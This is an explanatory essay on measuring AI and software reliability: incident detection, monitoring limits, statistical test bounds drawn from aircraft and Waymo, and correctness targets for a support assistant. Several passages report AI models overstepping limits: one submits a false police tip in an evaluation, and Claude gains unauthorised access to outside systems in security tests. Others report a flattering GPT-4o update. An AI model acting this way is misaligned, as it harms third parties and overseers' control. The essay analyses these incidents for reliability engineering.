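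Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described this and similar cases as having had minimal real-world impact. That was partly luck, because a spam filter had stopped the tip. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic then turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations and built software that blocked the known cases in tests. The police had never been Anthropic's customers, so they had no contract under which to claim anything.

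### Time to detection

Time to detection is how long the people running a service take to recognise a fault after it starts. For the faults in Claude, the published dates are mostly those of Anthropic's fixes, which put an upper limit on the time to detection.

| Fault | Where it arose | Start | Fix or discovery | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | Serving | August 5, 2025 | Fixes from September 4 to 18 | Users |
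| Corrupted output | Serving | August 2025 | Fix on September 2 | Users |
| Compiler bug | Serving | August 26, 2025 | Fixes from September 4 to 12 | Users |
| Lower default effort | Product | March 4, 2026 | Reversal on April 7 | Users |
| Deleted reasoning | Product | March 26, 2026 | Fix on April 10 | Users |
| Word limits | Product | April 16, 2026 | Reversal on April 20 | Users, then a broader evaluation |
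| Flattering update | Model | April 24, 2025 | Discovery by April 27 | OpenAI staff and users |
| False police tip | Model and test setup | July 18, 2026 | Discovery on September 28 | Anthropic, in its logs |

An ordinary outage is much faster to detect. A monitor using the uptime formula in AWS's or Google Cloud's contract would register a total outage in roughly five minutes. Small, partial outages take longer to notice, but they still leave error codes in the log.

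OpenAI took about three days to recognise what was wrong with its flattering update, more than 800 times as long as those five minutes. It took that long even though staff knew exactly when the model had changed, were watching for problems, and had released the update to all GPT-4o users in ChatGPT within two days. Anthropic's serving bugs overlapped and mostly affected small shares of requests, so the company had no obvious date for a before-and-after comparison. In the Philadelphia case, an automated test had produced the tip and a spam filter had set it aside, so there was no user to complain.

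### What monitoring could have caught

Availability monitoring would not have caught any of these faults, because it counts error codes and the replies carried success codes. Other automatic counts could have caught some of them, most easily the serving faults.

A written rule already says that short requests should go to ordinary servers, and the load balancer has both the length of each request and its destination. A program could count violations of that rule across all traffic with no human judgement. Engineers could also have caught the compiler bug by running a sample of requests through both the fast approximate method and a slower exact one, then comparing the tokens that each method selected. This would test whether the serving software had done what its designers intended, without anyone needing to know whether the reply was true. Odd characters are a little harder to check, since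 Thai letters are a fault in an answer about refunds but normal in a Thai lesson.

Product faults vary more in how easily software can detect them. The bug that deleted Claude's reasoning also made Claude Code reuse stored conversations less often, which software can count. The word limits shortened replies as intended but made the code worse, which Anthropic could find only by giving the model programming tasks and grading the results. The lower effort setting was a deliberate choice, so there was no malfunction for a monitor to detect.

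Monitoring is least helpful when the fault is in the model. A dashboard of thumbs-up ratings might have shown the flattering update as an improvement. For the false tip, software could have recorded or blocked every form the model tried to submit on an outside website. Blocking them would have stopped the tip, along with any harmless forms, without anyone having to decide whether the tip was false.

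These counters are easy to design after the event. To catch the March 26 bug in time, someone at Anthropic would have had to decide beforehand that a fall in reused conversations deserved an alarm. Error codes are useful because they don't require this foresight. A server returns one whether it has run out of memory or hit a bug that nobody had imagined, but a counter for behaviour protects mainly against the fault its designer thought of.

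Providers could still promise more than they do now. A contract could guarantee that each request will run on the intended servers, with the model version and settings the customer chose, and give the customer a credit for any breach. Software could check most of this on every request. Such a guarantee would have covered the misrouted requests of August 2025, but not the flattering version of GPT-4o, which ran as OpenAI had configured it.

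### Why these incidents don't give a failure rate

OpenAI and Anthropic chose to publish these accounts, and they could publish only what they had noticed. Three of the four incidents involve Anthropic, which may reflect how much it publishes. Even Anthropic does not usually share this much detail about its infrastructure, according to a passage of its 2025 postmortem quoted in Willison (2025). A bug that makes answers slightly worse for a few hundred customers may never appear in a report. The incidents therefore show that such failures happen, but not how often.

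Such incidents are difficult to count, even for a company with access to all its own logs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed the model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. It had missed a set of transcripts, and in August 2026 it found a fourth incident, from January, among them. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds. A first filter selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review turned up no further cases as serious as the first four.

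Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is one in about 120 million. The second rate is roughly 2,500 times lower, mainly because Anthropic had searched a much broader set of transcripts, many of which had nothing to do with security tests. Neither rate is a good guide to what a paying customer should expect. In all four incidents, Anthropic had incorrectly told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, and had left out the cybersecurity safeguards that come with its released models.

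## How much testing can show: aircraft software and self-driving cars

Published incidents don't give a failure rate, so a provider that wants one has to run tests. Engineers who build aircraft software worked out decades ago how much testing it takes to show a very low failure rate. The same calculation now applies to self-driving cars, which rely heavily on learned software.

### Tests without a failure

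Suppose the shop's assistant answers *n* test questions about refunds and gets them all right. Let *p* be the unknown probability that it fails on any one question. If the trials are independent, the probability of a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. A large *p* would make a clean run very unlikely, so the tester looks for the value of *p* at which the probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.0. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

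p ≈ 3/n.

This is the 95% upper confidence bound. If the test were repeated many times, a bound calculated this way would be at or above the true failure rate at least 95% of the time. After 3,000 clean answers, the bound is one failure in 1,000, the rate that a 99.9% uptime target permits. A bound of one in a million takes three million clean answers. For 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, so *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) gives a figure of 4.61 million tests for one in a million. A single failure raises the 95% bound to about 4.7/n, so a tester who sees one failure needs about 4.7 million trials in total to support a claim of one in a million.

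Running millions of tests can be quick. Ashmore, who worked at a British defence laboratory, tested a control program at 320 cases per second on each processor core, and most of that time went on checking the results. At that speed, three million tests take one core about two and a half hours. Ashmore could also test some small programs on every possible input. A program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three on-off flags has about 134 million inputs, which 32 cores can test in less than a day.

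Ashmore's grader was a formal specification that a computer could run. The shop has no such specification for most of what customers ask, and customers can type a practically unlimited range of messages. Grading three million replies at a minute each would take one person 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work.

### A billion hours

The most often quoted target for critical systems on passenger aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. Each aircraft also has many critical systems.

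A billion hours is about 114,000 years, and by the 3/n rule engineers would need three times that without a failure, or 342,000 years on one machine. Butler and Finelli of NASA, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), used an even stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets it fails once in ten billion hours on average. The first failure would take an average of 1.14 million years to appear with one copy of the system, about 114,000 years with ten copies and 114 years with 10,000. Butler and Finelli thought testers could rarely afford more than ten. Copies are much cheaper for a language model, which a provider can run on thousands of servers at once, but somebody still has to grade the output.

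Butler and Finelli also considered whether engineers could extrapolate from a shorter test. In one experimental program, the probability of failure on each input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft target after 23 repairs. But the 23rd fault would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

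Another idea was to have three separate teams each write a version of a program, and to have the versions vote on each output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. Knight and Leveson tested for independence by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independent failures would. According to Littlewood and Strigini, one reason is that an input that is hard for one team tends to be hard for the others. Language models can likewise agree on a wrong answer.

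A long test can also make versions look independent when they aren't. Suppose that each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in ten million hours. A test lasting 100 years would probably show no joint failures. Engineers who took this as proof of independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-critical electronics, recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that such testing can rarely demonstrate extremely low failure rates. Developers of safety-critical software therefore rely mostly on evidence about how they designed and checked it. Ashmore considers the large amount of such software in use good evidence that this approach works, but the approach doesn't produce a failure rate.

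### An even chance of lasting as long again

Littlewood and Strigini instead asked how long a system will keep working if it has already run for some time without failing. They used Bayesian inference, in which an observer assigns probabilities to possible failure rates and revises those probabilities as evidence comes in.

Suppose failures occur at a constant but unknown rate λ per hour. The probability of running for t₀ hours without a failure is then e^(−λt₀). An observer with no other evidence might begin by treating every rate as equally plausible. After a clean run of t₀ hours, the observer's probability density for λ is t₀e^(−λt₀), which favours low rates. Averaging the chance of surviving another t hours over that density gives

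R(t) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−λt) · t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀/(t₀ + t).

If t equals t₀, the result is one half. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and a 10% chance of lasting another 9,000. For an even chance of lasting another billion hours, a system must already have run for a billion hours without failing. Under the same density, there is a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 3/t₀, which agrees with the earlier bound.

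### Why a count of faults is not a failure rate

Software teams often report how many faults they have found and repaired, but this number can mislead because some faults very rarely cause failures. In a study of nine large IBM products, Adams found that about a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Zhao calculates that repairing a hundred such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while repairing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2, ten times as many.

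Frequent faults also tend to appear first, so each further improvement takes longer. In a military-style command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini discuss, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

A fault that occurs on average once in 5,000 years of operation is rare for one user, but across 5,000 machines it will occur about once a year. Popular AI models have far more users than that, so their providers can expect to see faults that hardly any single customer would.

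Testers who try to provoke a language model into bad behaviour produce a list of faults. Zhao distinguishes this debug testing from acceptance testing, in which testers sample requests in the proportions that users send them. A hundred strange prompts that make the shop's assistant misstate the refund period may matter less than one ordinary question about coats that it often gets wrong. Some statistical methods use difficult cases to estimate how often rare failures happen with fewer samples, but they must correct for how often each case occurs in real use.

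### 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the clean-run calculation to self-driving cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. For Kalra and Paddock, who worked at the research organisation RAND, the benchmark was whether a self-driving car could show a rate no higher than that. If R is the probability of driving one mile without a death and C is the confidence required, the number of miles is

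n = ln(1 − C)/ln(R) = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance, and they would have to do it without a fatal crash. The equivalent distances for more common events are much shorter, at 3.9 million miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes.

The 275 million miles would show only that the cars are probably no worse than people. Kalra and Paddock calculated that testers would need 8.8 billion miles to estimate the cars' death rate to within 20% if it were close to the human rate. If the cars' true rate were 20% below the human rate, testers would need 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating an improvement, which would take the same hundred cars about 500 years.

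In December 2025, Derek Jones, a software researcher, objected on a safety engineers' mailing list that the test fleet could be larger than a hundred cars. A fleet of 100,000, each driving for an hour on 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking how to justify mass operation before allowing it. Strigini has the better argument, because Jones's plan would test unproven cars by putting a large number of them on the road. AI providers also see far more conversations after a release than before it, but by then any failures affect their customers.

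### Waymo's crash record

Waymo operates driverless taxis in several American cities. It reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026, which is close to Kalra and Paddock's figure.

Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports that federal rules require it to file. It includes crashes that were somebody else's fault and injuries to anyone involved. For comparison, it uses police crash records for human-driven passenger vehicles in the same areas, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figures to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police.

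The table shows the crash counts implied by Waymo's published figures. The intervals use the exact Poisson method, which is standard for counts of rare events, and treat the human rate as known.

| Most serious outcome | Expected crashes at the human rate | Waymo's crashes | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
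| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

These differences are far too large to be due to chance. However, the intervals cover only random variation, and the comparison could still be biased. For example, the correction for unreported human crashes is a national estimate that may not suit each city. Without the correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%, so it accounts for only a small part of the result.

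The human benchmark also includes drunk and tired drivers and people in old cars. That makes it suitable for measuring the effect of replacing average drivers with Waymo's cars, but a sober, attentive driver in a new car would be harder to beat. Waymo partly addresses this objection by citing an insurance study, still under peer review, in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims over 25 million miles than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

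Waymo also has an interest in the outcome. Its method has passed peer review, most recently in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covered the first 56.7 million miles, and anyone can download the data. The best independent check is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. IIHS counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, and found 64 in about 50 million driverless miles. That was 68% below the human rate, with an interval of roughly 59% to 75% by the same Poisson method. For injury crashes, the reduction was 81%, very close to Waymo's own figure.

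IIHS was less satisfied with the federal crash reports. Its researchers had to remove hundreds of duplicates and judge for themselves which crashes were serious enough to count. Companies must report crashes but not mileage, which only Waymo publishes, so outsiders can't calculate the other companies' crash rates.

The total also combines kinds of crash with different results. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 12 crashes that set off an airbag, compared with 241 expected at the human rate. For head-on crashes, the figures were 9 and 13, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

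In Los Angeles, Waymo had no crashes causing serious injury or death in 67.1 million miles. By the 3/n rule, the upper bound on its rate of such crashes is 3/67.1, or 0.045 per million miles, well below the human rate of 0.15. Waymo also had none in Atlanta, but it drove only 8.6 million miles there. The upper bound for Atlanta is 0.35, above the human rate of 0.22, so the record doesn't yet show that Waymo is safer than human drivers there.

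### Deaths

Waymo has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it does not list deaths separately. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, about three people would have died over 271.3 million miles. Even a record of no deaths over that distance would fall just short of the 95% standard. The national rate includes freeways and country roads, so it is a rough guide to city streets.

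How much further Waymo needs to drive depends on how safe its cars are. If they reduce deaths by 80%, about as much as they reduce injury crashes, then roughly 580 million miles, about twice the current total, would give Waymo a better than 80% chance of showing that they beat the 2013 death rate. If they reduce deaths by only 20%, Waymo will need the 11 billion miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, about forty times the current total.

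Simulation offers some evidence in the meantime. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with the company's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But simulating past human crashes can't reveal the kinds of crash that only a self-driving car would cause.

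### What the calculations assume

The 3/n bound assumes that trials are independent, which is hard to verify. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, used a model in which failures can cluster. Suppose a system fails on one request in 1,000 overall, but each failure has a 90% chance of leading straight to another. If failures were independent, the system would pass 3,000 tests in a row only 5% of the time. With this clustering, it passes 74% of the time, and the tester needs about 30,000 clean tests to reach the same bound. Failures can cluster this way among the messages in one customer's conversation.

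Testers must also choose cases that represent real use. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no method for converting a failure rate measured in one environment into a rate for another. Waymo's cities get hardly any snow, so its record is very weak evidence of how its cars would drive in a blizzard. The shop has a similar problem if it tests its assistant in June and customers start asking about unwanted gifts in January.

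The grader also has to recognise the failures. If it misses half of them at random, *n* tests with no recorded failures support a bound of only 6/n. A wrong refund period or a false police tip is easier to overlook than a crash that sets off an airbag.

Finally, the system has to stay the same during and after the test. Strigini accepts that this and similar assumptions are usually false, but he still finds the calculation useful because it shows how little the evidence would support even under ideal conditions.

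### What an update does to old evidence

A repair may introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one than it fixed. For safety-critical software, Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to gain high confidence in a repair other than running the new version for a long time without a failure caused by the change. On a strict view, every update resets *n* to zero.

Waymo combines the miles from all its software releases. This is common in car safety research and gives a fair measure of the service's effect so far, but it doesn't show how safe the next release will be. If Waymo had divided its miles equally among 20 releases, each would have driven 13.6 million miles. Even for a release with no serious crashes, the upper bound on the serious crash rate would be 0.22 per million miles, slightly above the human rate of 0.21. Waymo therefore approves each release through a separate process with its own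 tests and acceptance criteria.

AI providers have the same difficulty. If the shop grades 10,000 replies a month and the provider changes the model every month, the best possible bound on any version's failure rate is three in 10,000, no matter how many years the shop keeps testing. Version pinning lets the evidence accumulate, but it doesn't protect against changes outside the model, as Claude's serving bugs showed.

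In practice, old evidence still has some value after a small change. Engineers in other fields often improve a trusted design one part at a time and keep much of their confidence in the rest. This is harder to justify for software, where a small edit can have large effects, and harder still for a language model, because further training can change all its parameters at once.

### How much prior evidence can save

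The main objection to these enormous numbers is that developers don't start from ignorance. Before a car drives its first mile on a public road, its developer has reviewed the design, run simulations and tested the car on closed tracks. Strigini considers it more realistic to ask how much driving without incident adds to the confidence that this work already supports.

Conservative Bayesian inference is a cautious way to do this. An ordinary Bayesian calculation requires a probability for every possible failure rate, which few assessors could honestly provide. The conservative version needs only one or two statements, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is below this value". It then finds the least favourable set of probabilities consistent with those statements.

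Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a car's death rate is at most ε, a hundredth of the human rate *p*. In the least favourable case, the rate is exactly ε with probability 90% and barely above *p* with probability 10%. The odds that the car is good enough are 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1. A clean run of *n* miles has probability e^(−εn) if the car is good and about e^(−pn) if it is not, so it multiplies the odds by e^((p − ε)n). The assessor needs

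e^((p − ε)n) = 19/9, or n = ln(19/9)/(p − ε) ≈ 69 million miles.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) also reports a figure of 69 million miles, compared with Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. With equally strong prior evidence, supporting a claim of fewer than one failure in a million trials would take about 750,000 failure-free trials instead of three million.

Prior evidence thus cuts the test by a factor of four, but only if the assessor is 90% sure beforehand that the car is a hundred times better than required. With only 50% confidence, the test would take about 273 million miles and the saving would almost disappear. The conservative method can also require more driving than the alternatives. In the 2020 study, it required 10 to 20 times more miles under the assumption that 43 people had died during testing, as in one of Kalra and Paddock's examples.

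Strong prior confidence is hard to justify. If a developer's last ten products all met their reliability targets, and there is no other evidence, a formula that Littlewood and Strigini use gives the next one an 11 in 12 chance of doing the same. That might be just enough to justify 90% confidence, but few developers have ten comparable products whose failure rates they know. Dong, Huang and colleagues propose another source of evidence for image classifiers and similar learned components in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021). They test how often small changes to an input alter the result, and weight the findings by how often such inputs occur in use. The approach is promising for a component with a narrow task, but for a model that answers customers' questions, it is much harder to say which changes to a question should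 leave the answer the same.

Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, observes that expensive safety analyses done before a system enters service are "so often wrong", and he doesn't attribute this to dishonesty. An assessor who claimed 90% confidence in the car when the evidence justified only 50% would report 95% confidence after 69 million clean miles, although the correct figure would be 68%.

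## Writing a reliability target for a customer-support assistant

Tests for aircraft and cars take so long because the targets are so strict. A company with a customer-support assistant could accept a looser target, such as 99% correct answers each month, and manage it with an error budget as it does for uptime. If that worked, guaranteeing behaviour would be only a little harder than guaranteeing availability. The idea is partly right, and site reliability engineers already set correctness targets for some systems.

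### Correctness indicators

Google's worked example of a correctness indicator is for a data pipeline, a program that turns players' results in a mobile game into a league table. Engineers keep some hand-checked data in the game's database, and the indicator is the share of the resulting entries that are correct each time the pipeline runs.

This works well for a league table because a written rule gives every input one correct output. If the pipeline adds up 50 varied test scores correctly, it will probably add up the rest. A support assistant follows no such rule, so 50 correct answers are weaker evidence that the next one will be correct.

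Newman (2023), in *Reimagining Correctness SLOs*, starts from the problem that engineers usually can't tell whether a single transaction is correct. Newman, a site reliability engineer at the financial company USAA, proposes judging the total instead. No single flip from a coin-flipping program is wrong, but if 99% of the flips land heads, the program is broken. Engineers choose an ideal rate *r* and an allowed deviation *d*, and the program misses its target when

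|r − observed rate| > d.

If the ideal is 50% heads and the allowed deviation is 2 percentage points, 47% misses the target and 51% meets it. Newman suggests similar targets for the share of credit card applications that a system approves and the share of recommendations that users click on.

A shop could do the same with its assistant. Suppose the assistant normally tells 70% of customers who ask about a refund that they qualify. If the share jumps to 85% after an update, something has probably gone wrong, and the shop can tell without checking whether any particular answer was correct. The method needs plenty of traffic. In 1,000 fair coin flips, the share of heads misses Newman's target by chance about one time in five, but in 10,000 flips it almost never does.

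Errors that cancel out don't show up in totals. If the assistant wrongly refuses 5% of customers and wrongly accepts another 5%, the share is still 70%. Rare errors don't show up either, because one leaked account in 10,000 conversations hardly changes any total.

In practice, engineers who run language models often fall back on error codes to measure reliability. In *Dashboards & Dragons*, a talk about Bloomberg's AI platform, Griffith and Furino (2025) named the correctness of model output as a key issue. But their worked example of an objective requires more than 99.9% of requests to succeed, and counts every reply without a server error code as a success. Google advises engineers to start from what users care about, not what is measurable, but concedes that what users care about is often difficult or impossible to measure.

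### A limit of 2.5% on severe failures

Zhao gives an example of a target for behaviour itself. A company has an assistant that reads a restricted summary of a customer's account, looks up the company's policies and answers questions about bills. It can recommend passing a case to a person but can't change the account. The company accepts a new version only if the 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of a severe failure in a conversation about a billing dispute is below 2.5%. Zhao chose the 2.5% purely for illustration.

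The test can be short if nothing goes wrong. By the same clean-run calculation as for aircraft and cars, the company needs

(1 − 0.025)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(0.975) ≈ 118.3.

So 119 independent conversations without a severe failure are enough. A person who spends ten minutes on each can grade them in about 20 hours, which makes a statistical guarantee about behaviour practical for a target like this.

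However, a fairly good assistant would usually fail this test. If its true rate of severe failures is 1%, well within the target, it has only a 30% chance of getting through 119 conversations without one. The company can allow some failures by planning a longer test. At most one severe failure in 188 conversations, or two in 250, supports the same bound. The company must choose the length in advance, because extending the test after each failure until the result looks good would make the 95% figure meaningless.

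In Zhao's illustration, the company estimates a failure rate of 1.8% with an upper bound of 2.9%, so it rejects the version. Twelve failures in about 670 conversations would give roughly those figures. The true rate may well be below 2.5%, but the evidence isn't strong enough to show it. If the company had graded 1,500 conversations and found 27 failures, the estimate would still be 1.8%, but the upper bound would be just under 2.5%.

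The target is also very loose. An assistant that barely met it would have an 8% chance of getting through 100 conversations without a severe failure. At a company with 10,000 billing disputes a month, it would have about 250 severe failures a month. Testing against a target of one in 10,000 would require about 30,000 clean conversations, which would take 5,000 hours to grade at ten minutes each.

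### What the company must decide before testing

The result applies only to a stated group of customers. A business with 40 phone lines has different billing disputes from a student with one, and an assistant may handle one group much better than the other.

The company also has to define a conversation. In Zhao's example, it starts with a new dispute and ends when the assistant answers or recommends a person, the customer gives up, or the exchange reaches a limit. The company needs a rule for whether each ending counts as a success. If handing over to a person always does, an assistant that hands over every case will pass the test despite being useless. Counting replies instead of conversations would also change the result. If a conversation has nine good replies and one that leaks an account number, the failure rate is 10% when counting replies and 100% when counting conversations.

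Severe failures in the example include giving materially wrong advice about a bill, disclosing private account information, and falsely stating that the dispute is resolved. Graders need written examples of each severity level so that two people would give the same conversation the same level.

The mix of questions, or operational profile, can matter as much as the choice of model. If *P(d)* is the share of conversations on topic *d* and *r(d)* is the failure rate on that topic, the overall failure rate is

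p = Σ P(d) · r(d).

In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025), Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested how much the mix changes the result. OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly answered 90.9% of a set of yes-or-no reading questions, but only 55.2% of a set of multiple-choice high-school reading questions. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% and 84% on the same two sets. The table shows the weighted averages for the three mixes they tried.

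| Share of high-school questions | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87.3% | 89.4% |
| 51.7% | 72.4% | 86.9% |
| 90% | 58.8% | 84.6% |

The two models are almost equal on the first mix and 26 points apart on the last. These mixes were invented, and a company can get a more realistic one by counting topics in its own records. But a new service has no records, and an old one has few on rare topics. Zhao suggests working with a range of plausible mixes when the company can't determine the actual one. A cautious company would then use the worst result in that range.

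Customers also word the same question in different ways. Zhao cites Sclar and colleagues, who found that changing a prompt's format without changing its meaning shifted the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, a small model from 2023, by up to 76 percentage points. That is an extreme case from an old model, and it doesn't show how often real users choose the bad formats. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested 15 models, the newest from mid-2026, on five rewordings of each task. The latest models were generally a little less sensitive to wording, but sensitivity still varied substantially between models.

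Suppose the billing assistant fails in 1% of conversations that open with a full sentence and in 10% of those that open with something like "charged twice??". If a fifth of customers write like that, the overall rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%, which is over the limit. Testers who typed only full sentences would estimate it at 1%.

Finally, the result needs a version number and an expiry date. The version number covers the model, the system prompt, the sampling settings, the document search, the filters and request routing. The grading rules need their own version number, because stricter rules raise the measured failure rate even if the assistant stays the same. Zhao recommends setting a review date and listing the changes that would require an earlier retest, such as a new prompt or a new group of customers.

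### Mostly false alarms

A company with many conversations will want a model to grade most of them. Suppose the true rate of severe failures is one in 10,000, and the grader catches 90% of failures but wrongly flags 1% of good conversations. A million conversations contain 100 failures, of which the grader flags 90. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 good conversations. Of the 10,089 flags, 99.1% are false. A company that counted every flag as a failure would report a failure rate of about 1%, a hundred times the true figure.

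The same grader's flags are much more reliable when failures are more common. At a failure rate of 2.5%, it would flag 22,500 real failures and 9,750 good conversations in every million conversations, so only 30% of its flags would be false.

In principle, the company can correct for the errors. If *q* is the share of conversations flagged and *p* the true failure rate, then

q = 0.9p + 0.01(1 − p), so p = (q − 0.01)/0.89.

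But this requires knowing the false-alarm rate very precisely. If the grader flags 1.1% of good conversations but the company believes it flags 1%, the formula gives a failure rate of 0.12%, twelve times the true rate of 0.01%.

Having people read every flagged conversation is safer. In this example they would read about 10,000 conversations instead of a million, and would find up to 90 of the 100 failures. To estimate how many failures the grader missed, the company has to test it on conversations known to contain failures, which are scarce when failures are rare. If the company has 30 such conversations and the grader catches 27, the 95% confidence interval for its catch rate runs from 73% to 98%.

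People make mistakes too. Zhao cites a study by Zhou and colleagues in which participants overlooked some of the models' errors, particularly on difficult questions. Model graders have other weaknesses, such as favouring longer answers or answers written by the same model. A second grader helps only if it doesn't share the first one's bias, and we can't tell whether they share a bias from the fact that they agree.

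### Conversations that fail together

The 119 conversations also have to be independent, and support records often aren't. Twenty replies to one customer all depend on the same account history. If a policy document contains the wrong late fee, every customer who asks about late fees may get the same wrong answer.

Survey statisticians have a formula for the information lost in this way. If *n* replies come in clusters of *m*, and the outcomes of two replies in the same cluster have correlation *ρ*, the replies carry about as much information as

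n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. For 2,000 replies in clusters of 20 with a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so the replies are worth about 300. If none of them failed, a company that ignored the clusters would report an upper bound of 0.15%, although the evidence supports only about 1%. The formula strictly concerns the precision of an average, so it is a rough guide for a run without failures.

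The company can avoid much of this loss by choosing its sample well. One conversation from each of 119 customers provides more information than 600 replies from 30 customers, which by the same formula are equivalent to about 90 independent ones. Spreading the sample over many weeks and topics also helps, though a wrong policy document could still cause the same error in conversations with different customers.

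### Why an error budget reacts too late

Suppose the company has a much better assistant, with one severe failure in 100,000 conversations, and grades 1,000 conversations a day. Even a perfect grader would find a severe failure only about once every 100 days on average. If the assistant handles 100,000 conversations a day, about 100 customers will on average have suffered a severe failure by the time the company finds its first.

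An update that made the assistant fail ten times as often would also be hard to notice. The first failure in the sample would take ten days on average to appear, and there would be a 5% chance of seeing none for a month. A single failure in that month would be weak evidence that the update was worse, because the old version had a 26% chance of producing at least one in the same period.

Engineers who manage uptime can react within minutes. The alerts that Newman adapts for correctness targets compare the rate over the past five minutes and the past hour with the permitted deviation. With 1,000 graded conversations a day, the company gets about 42 results an hour, or three or four every five minutes, which is far too few for such an alert.

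A budget works much better for common failures. If 2% of conversations leave a dispute unresolved, the graders will see about 20 a day. If the rate rose to 4%, they would see about 40 the next day, an increase very unlikely to be chance. The company could then pause new releases until the rate recovered. Google advises writing such steps into a policy that product managers, developers and operations staff all approve beforehand. For a leak of account data, the company would have to act on the first confirmed case, because waiting for a budget to run out would mean accepting more leaks.

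Graders would find rare failures sooner if they focused on suspicious conversations, such as those in which the assistant mentions an account number. The company would then have to correct its estimate of the failure rate, because these conversations are not a random sample, and it would still miss failures in conversations that looked ordinary.

### Awkward wording and leaked accounts

Suppose a company allows 1,000 bad conversations in a million, whatever is wrong with them. In March, 940 conversations contain awkward wording and 10 reveal another customer's account data. In April, after an update, 400 contain awkward wording and 500 reveal account data. The total falls from 950 to 900, so the company uses less of its error budget in April, even though leaks rise fiftyfold.

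Giving leaks more weight helps but doesn't solve the problem. If one leak counts as much as 100 awkward replies, the company can make up for a leak by fixing 100 awkward replies, even though this doesn't help the customer whose data leaked.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%. They recommend treating safety as a separate, hard limit. However, their safety score is itself an average. They multiply the probability of a violation by its average severity, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high severity, and subtract the result from one. An agent with low-severity violations in 4% of tasks scores 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99, the same as an agent with high-severity violations in 1% of tasks (1 − 0.01 × 1). A company choosing between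 the two would need the breakdown by severity, which Rabanser and colleagues also provide for their customer-service tests.

Google suggests different objectives for different classes of request, such as 99.99% availability for paying customers and 99.9% for free users. A support assistant needs a separate objective for each class of failure. These are harder to apply because a company knows whether a user is a paying customer before the assistant replies, but learns how severe a failure is only after someone grades the conversation.

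Zhao's target has a milder form of the same problem, because severe failures include both wrong advice and leaked data. A 2.5% limit might be tolerable for wrong advice that staff can correct later, but nobody would accept leaks in one in 40 conversations. Testing for a separate limit of one leak per million conversations would require far more grading than most companies could afford. The company would do better to restrict what the assistant can reach. If the software lets the assistant open only the logged-in customer's account, it can't leak anyone else's account data, whatever the model writes.

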